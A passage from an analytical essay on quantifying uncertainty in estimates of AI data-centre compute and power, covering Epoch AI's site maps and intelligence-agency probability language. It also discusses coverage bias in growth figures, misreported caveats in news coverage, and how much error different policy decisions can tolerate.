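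The row for assumptions probably helps the most. ODNI requires analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Epoch AI partly does this by ranking its own estimates, with the most confidence in Nvidia's and the least in Amazon's. The warning about Amazon was justified, because Epoch AI's first estimate for Trainium2 was 1.8 times the figure Amazon later gave, while most of the database's 90% intervals allow for a factor of only about 1.5 in either direction.

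### Words for probability

Some claims on a map, such as who rents a building, have no natural interval. US and British intelligence analysts use fixed terms to express how likely such claims are.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
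| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The two scales can describe the same probability differently. A claim with a 40% chance of being true is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also leaves gaps between its bands, so an analyst does not have to decide whether a claim is 79% or 81% likely. Seven bands may still be too many to use well, and an article in The Cipher Brief proposes cutting the American scale to four.

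PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that uncertainty is expressed in words because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Estimates of megawatts and chips mostly are based on such data, so it makes sense to give numbers for those and use words for yes-or-no claims. Epoch AI labels its claims about owners and users "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Fixed probability ranges would improve these labels, because a reader cannot tell whether "speculative" means a 20% or a 50% chance.

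Confidence describes how solid the basis for a judgement is, which is different from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The American directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A short paper from the National Intelligence University gives an example of how the two can conflict. An analyst can plausibly say that one country will "probably" invade another and have moderate confidence in that, but it makes no sense to say that it "almost certainly" will and have low confidence.

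An analyst could write that the Horinger campus very likely has between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e. In a separate sentence, the analyst could state moderate confidence, because the cooling towers are visible but nobody outside Huawei has confirmed the chips. PHIA also asks analysts to say, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence, which here would be a chip count from Huawei or one of its suppliers.

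### Scatter and bias in a total

Suppose a map has 50 sites of equal size, with independent errors, and that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, as Epoch AI reports for IT power. Because the errors are factors, it is easiest to work in natural logarithms. In a normal distribution, 80% of values fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation for one site is

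ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28 = 0.26

The standard deviation for the total is therefore

0.26 ÷ √50 = 0.037

and an 80% interval of 1.28 × 0.037, or about 5% either way. Epoch AI's real map behaves much like this one, because its few very large sites make the scatter in its total about what 49 equal sites would give, or slightly worse.

All the sites might also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.15 in log terms, about the size of the mistake an analyst makes by using a peak PUE of 1.2 when 1.4 is right.

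√(0.037² + 0.15²) = 0.155

1.28 × 0.155 = 0.198, and e^0.198 ≈ 1.22

With shared error included, the total is uncertain by about 22%. Mapping 500 sites instead of 50 would reduce that to 21%. A publisher who quotes the 5% figure is assuming no shared error and should say so.

Errors in estimates for different sites can be correlated, as Epoch AI's figures for Google show. In its June data, Epoch AI estimated 80,000 H100e at Google's Papillion site, 140,000 at Omaha and 38,000 in the first building at Council Bluffs. Its current estimates are 101,000, 199,000 and 68,000. All three rose, by 26% to 79%, presumably because Epoch AI revised one set of assumptions about Google's chips. Averaging over more Google sites would not have revealed the error.

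### Scaling up from a partial map

If a map covers 46% of the total, the total is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2, times what the map shows. The published 90% interval for coverage is 30% to 79%, which gives a multiplier between 1.3 and 3.3. Epoch AI's 96 mapped sites have 15.1 GW of IT power, so the estimated total is 33 GW, with a range of 19 to 50 GW, if the unmapped sites have the same compute per megawatt.

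Dividing the map's compute by its coverage to estimate the worldwide total is pointless, because the coverage figure comes from chip sales and the division returns the sales estimate. It is better to quote that estimate directly, with its own interval. Uncertainty about sales could also account for most of the width of the coverage interval. If the worldwide total is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, as most of the sales database's figures are, that alone would spread the coverage from 31% to 69%.

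The multiplier also applies only to the world as a whole. An analyst who had mapped only Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and Ulanqab would need a multiplier of about 6 to 12 to reach the published estimates for China.

### Levels and trends

A map that always covers the same fifth of the world's compute is badly wrong about the level and exactly right about the growth rate. Trouble starts when coverage changes:

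growth on the map = true growth × new coverage ÷ old coverage

If true capacity doubles while coverage rises from 15% to 46%, the map shows

2 × 46 ÷ 15 ≈ 6.1

so a reader sees sixfold growth, three times the true rate. Something similar happened in the first months of Epoch AI's map. By the end of March 2026 Epoch AI had mapped 5.2 million H100e, twice the 2.5 million of its launch in November. Its estimate of the compute sold worldwide had grown by only about a third, to 20.2 million, and some of that third may be a revision.

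Choosing sites because they are growing has a similar effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA's 93 large AI sites went from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. The agency picked sites that were under construction or expanding, so many of them must have started near zero. The more than eightfold rise describes those sites well but would be a poor estimate of how fast the world's AI capacity grew.

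One remedy is to choose a set of sites at the start and follow only those, though this misses new sites. Another is to track the largest site at each date, since missing a hundred small ones does not affect the record. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch randomly altered the data within their error ranges 1,000 times and got growth rates mostly between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or doubling every five to ten months. It calls this range illustrative and does not claim it is a true confidence interval. It also warns that it may have missed a record-holding site outside the United States.

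Growth in the stock of chips also differs from growth in new purchases. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

A trend line should use one version of the data throughout. Someone who took Zhangbei's June figure from an old download and its December figure from the current page would conclude that Alibaba had removed three quarters of its chips.

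### How caveats get lost

When Epoch AI launched its map, it wrote on its website that "this subset", the first 13 sites, was an estimated 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted the sentence correctly, just after saying that the map likely covered only a fraction of the world's data centres.

*A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, a TechSpot article by Jacobs, reverses Epoch AI's coverage figure. Citing 404 Media's interview with an Epoch AI researcher, it describes data centres so obscure that no news report or database mentions them, then attributes about 15% of AI compute to "this hidden subset". A reader would conclude that Epoch AI had mapped 85% of the world's AI compute. Scaling up the mapped 2.5 million H100e on that basis gives a total of 2.9 million, about a fifth of the actual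 estimate of 15 million.

Jacobs reversed the estimate, but Epoch AI's wording made that mistake easy to make. "Our 13 sites hold about 15% of the world's AI compute, and the other 85% is not on the map" would have been much harder to misread.

Both articles also reported capacity as consumption. 404 Media wrote that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio "uses" 691 MW, and Jacobs wrote that it "draws" roughly that much. At 60% to 80% of capacity, the average would be 415 to 553 MW. Both articles describe Epoch AI's $18 billion figure for the site as the cost of construction, but Epoch AI's cost estimates also include computing hardware, which makes up about two thirds of the total.

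Writers can also attach a caveat to the wrong number. A June 2026 brief from Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Epoch AI had found global AI compute doubling every seven months, and its headline added that the figure covered only 10–20% of the total. That percentage describes the coverage of Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, but the growth rate comes from the far more complete chip sales database.

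Other outlets did better. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish report on the same launch, gave the 15% correctly and included Epoch AI's 80% range for its power estimates, which was then 66% to 150% of the estimate. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which animates Epoch AI's data, states that it draws a straight line between two observations of a site, and that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese because of what researchers can verify, not where companies are building.

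### Publishing rough figures or withholding them

One reason to publish an estimate is that insiders have proprietary data and most people in the public debate do not, as Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media. Publishing also makes it possible to counter worse estimates. Koomey and his colleagues could answer Huber and Mills's claims about the Internet only by publishing their own estimate.

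Intelligence agencies have faced the same choice. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Britain's Defence Intelligence posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter a week before Russian forces entered Ukraine, and has continued to publish assessments of the war that use set terms for probability.

There are arguments for not publishing. The 15% story shows how quickly a caveat can disappear, and a wrong number from a respected source is hard to correct. Publishing can also make evidence harder to get, which is why Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese clusters in one of its databases. And anyone hiding a data centre can learn from a map of known sites which designs and places searchers already recognise.

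These objections are much stronger for individual sites than for totals. An interval for a whole country gives owners little to react to, and no company suffers if it is wrong. A "speculative" claim that a named company rents a particular campus could do serious damage, especially now that the United States has restricted leasing to Chinese companies, as it began to do in November. It would be reasonable to publish totals with their intervals, even very wide ones, and hold back tenants' names until the evidence is better than speculative.

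### Which decisions can tolerate a factor of two

A wide interval does not matter if the decision would be the same at both ends. Suppose the United States holds half of the 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025, or about 10 million. Zakaria's central estimate for China, 2.8 million, includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the true figure were double that, 5.6 million, the United States would still have almost twice as much. An error this large would not affect a policy that depends only on which country is ahead, but these figures are not enough to decide on a policy that depends on China being at least three years behind.

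Forecasters of AI progress can also tolerate an error of a factor of two. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling the estimate moves a forecast by about seven months. Deciding whether to collect better data requires even less precision. The proposed EIA survey would cost its respondents a little over $1 million a year in total, which seems worth paying whether US data centres use 200 TWh or 400 TWh.

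A wide range is a much bigger problem for grid investment. LBNL's range for US data centres in 2028 is 325 to 580 TWh, a factor of 1.8. The gap of 255 TWh is an average load of 29 GW, equivalent to 29 large power stations running continuously. Planners also have to commit early. Tom's Hardware reports the IEA's estimate that renewable power plants take one to five years to complete and that transmission works can take three to five times longer. Where possible, planners should build in stages and require signed contracts or meter readings before each stage.

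Uncertainty matters more for legal thresholds, because a small error can change whether the law applies. Suppose a rule covers sites with more than 50 MW of IT power, and a satellite analyst estimates that a site has 60 MW. If 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, there is still about a one in four chance that the site is below the threshold. The estimate would have to reach 77 MW before the regulator could be 95% sure that the site is above it. An estimate of 60 MW is a good reason to ask the owner for the electricity bill, but a poor basis for a fine.

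An international limit on AI compute would be the hardest case. If inspectors could measure a country's total only to within a factor of two, a country with twice the permitted amount could appear to comply, and one within the limit could appear to exceed it. Inspectors would need to count the chips at declared sites, and they could use satellite estimates to decide where to look for undeclared ones.
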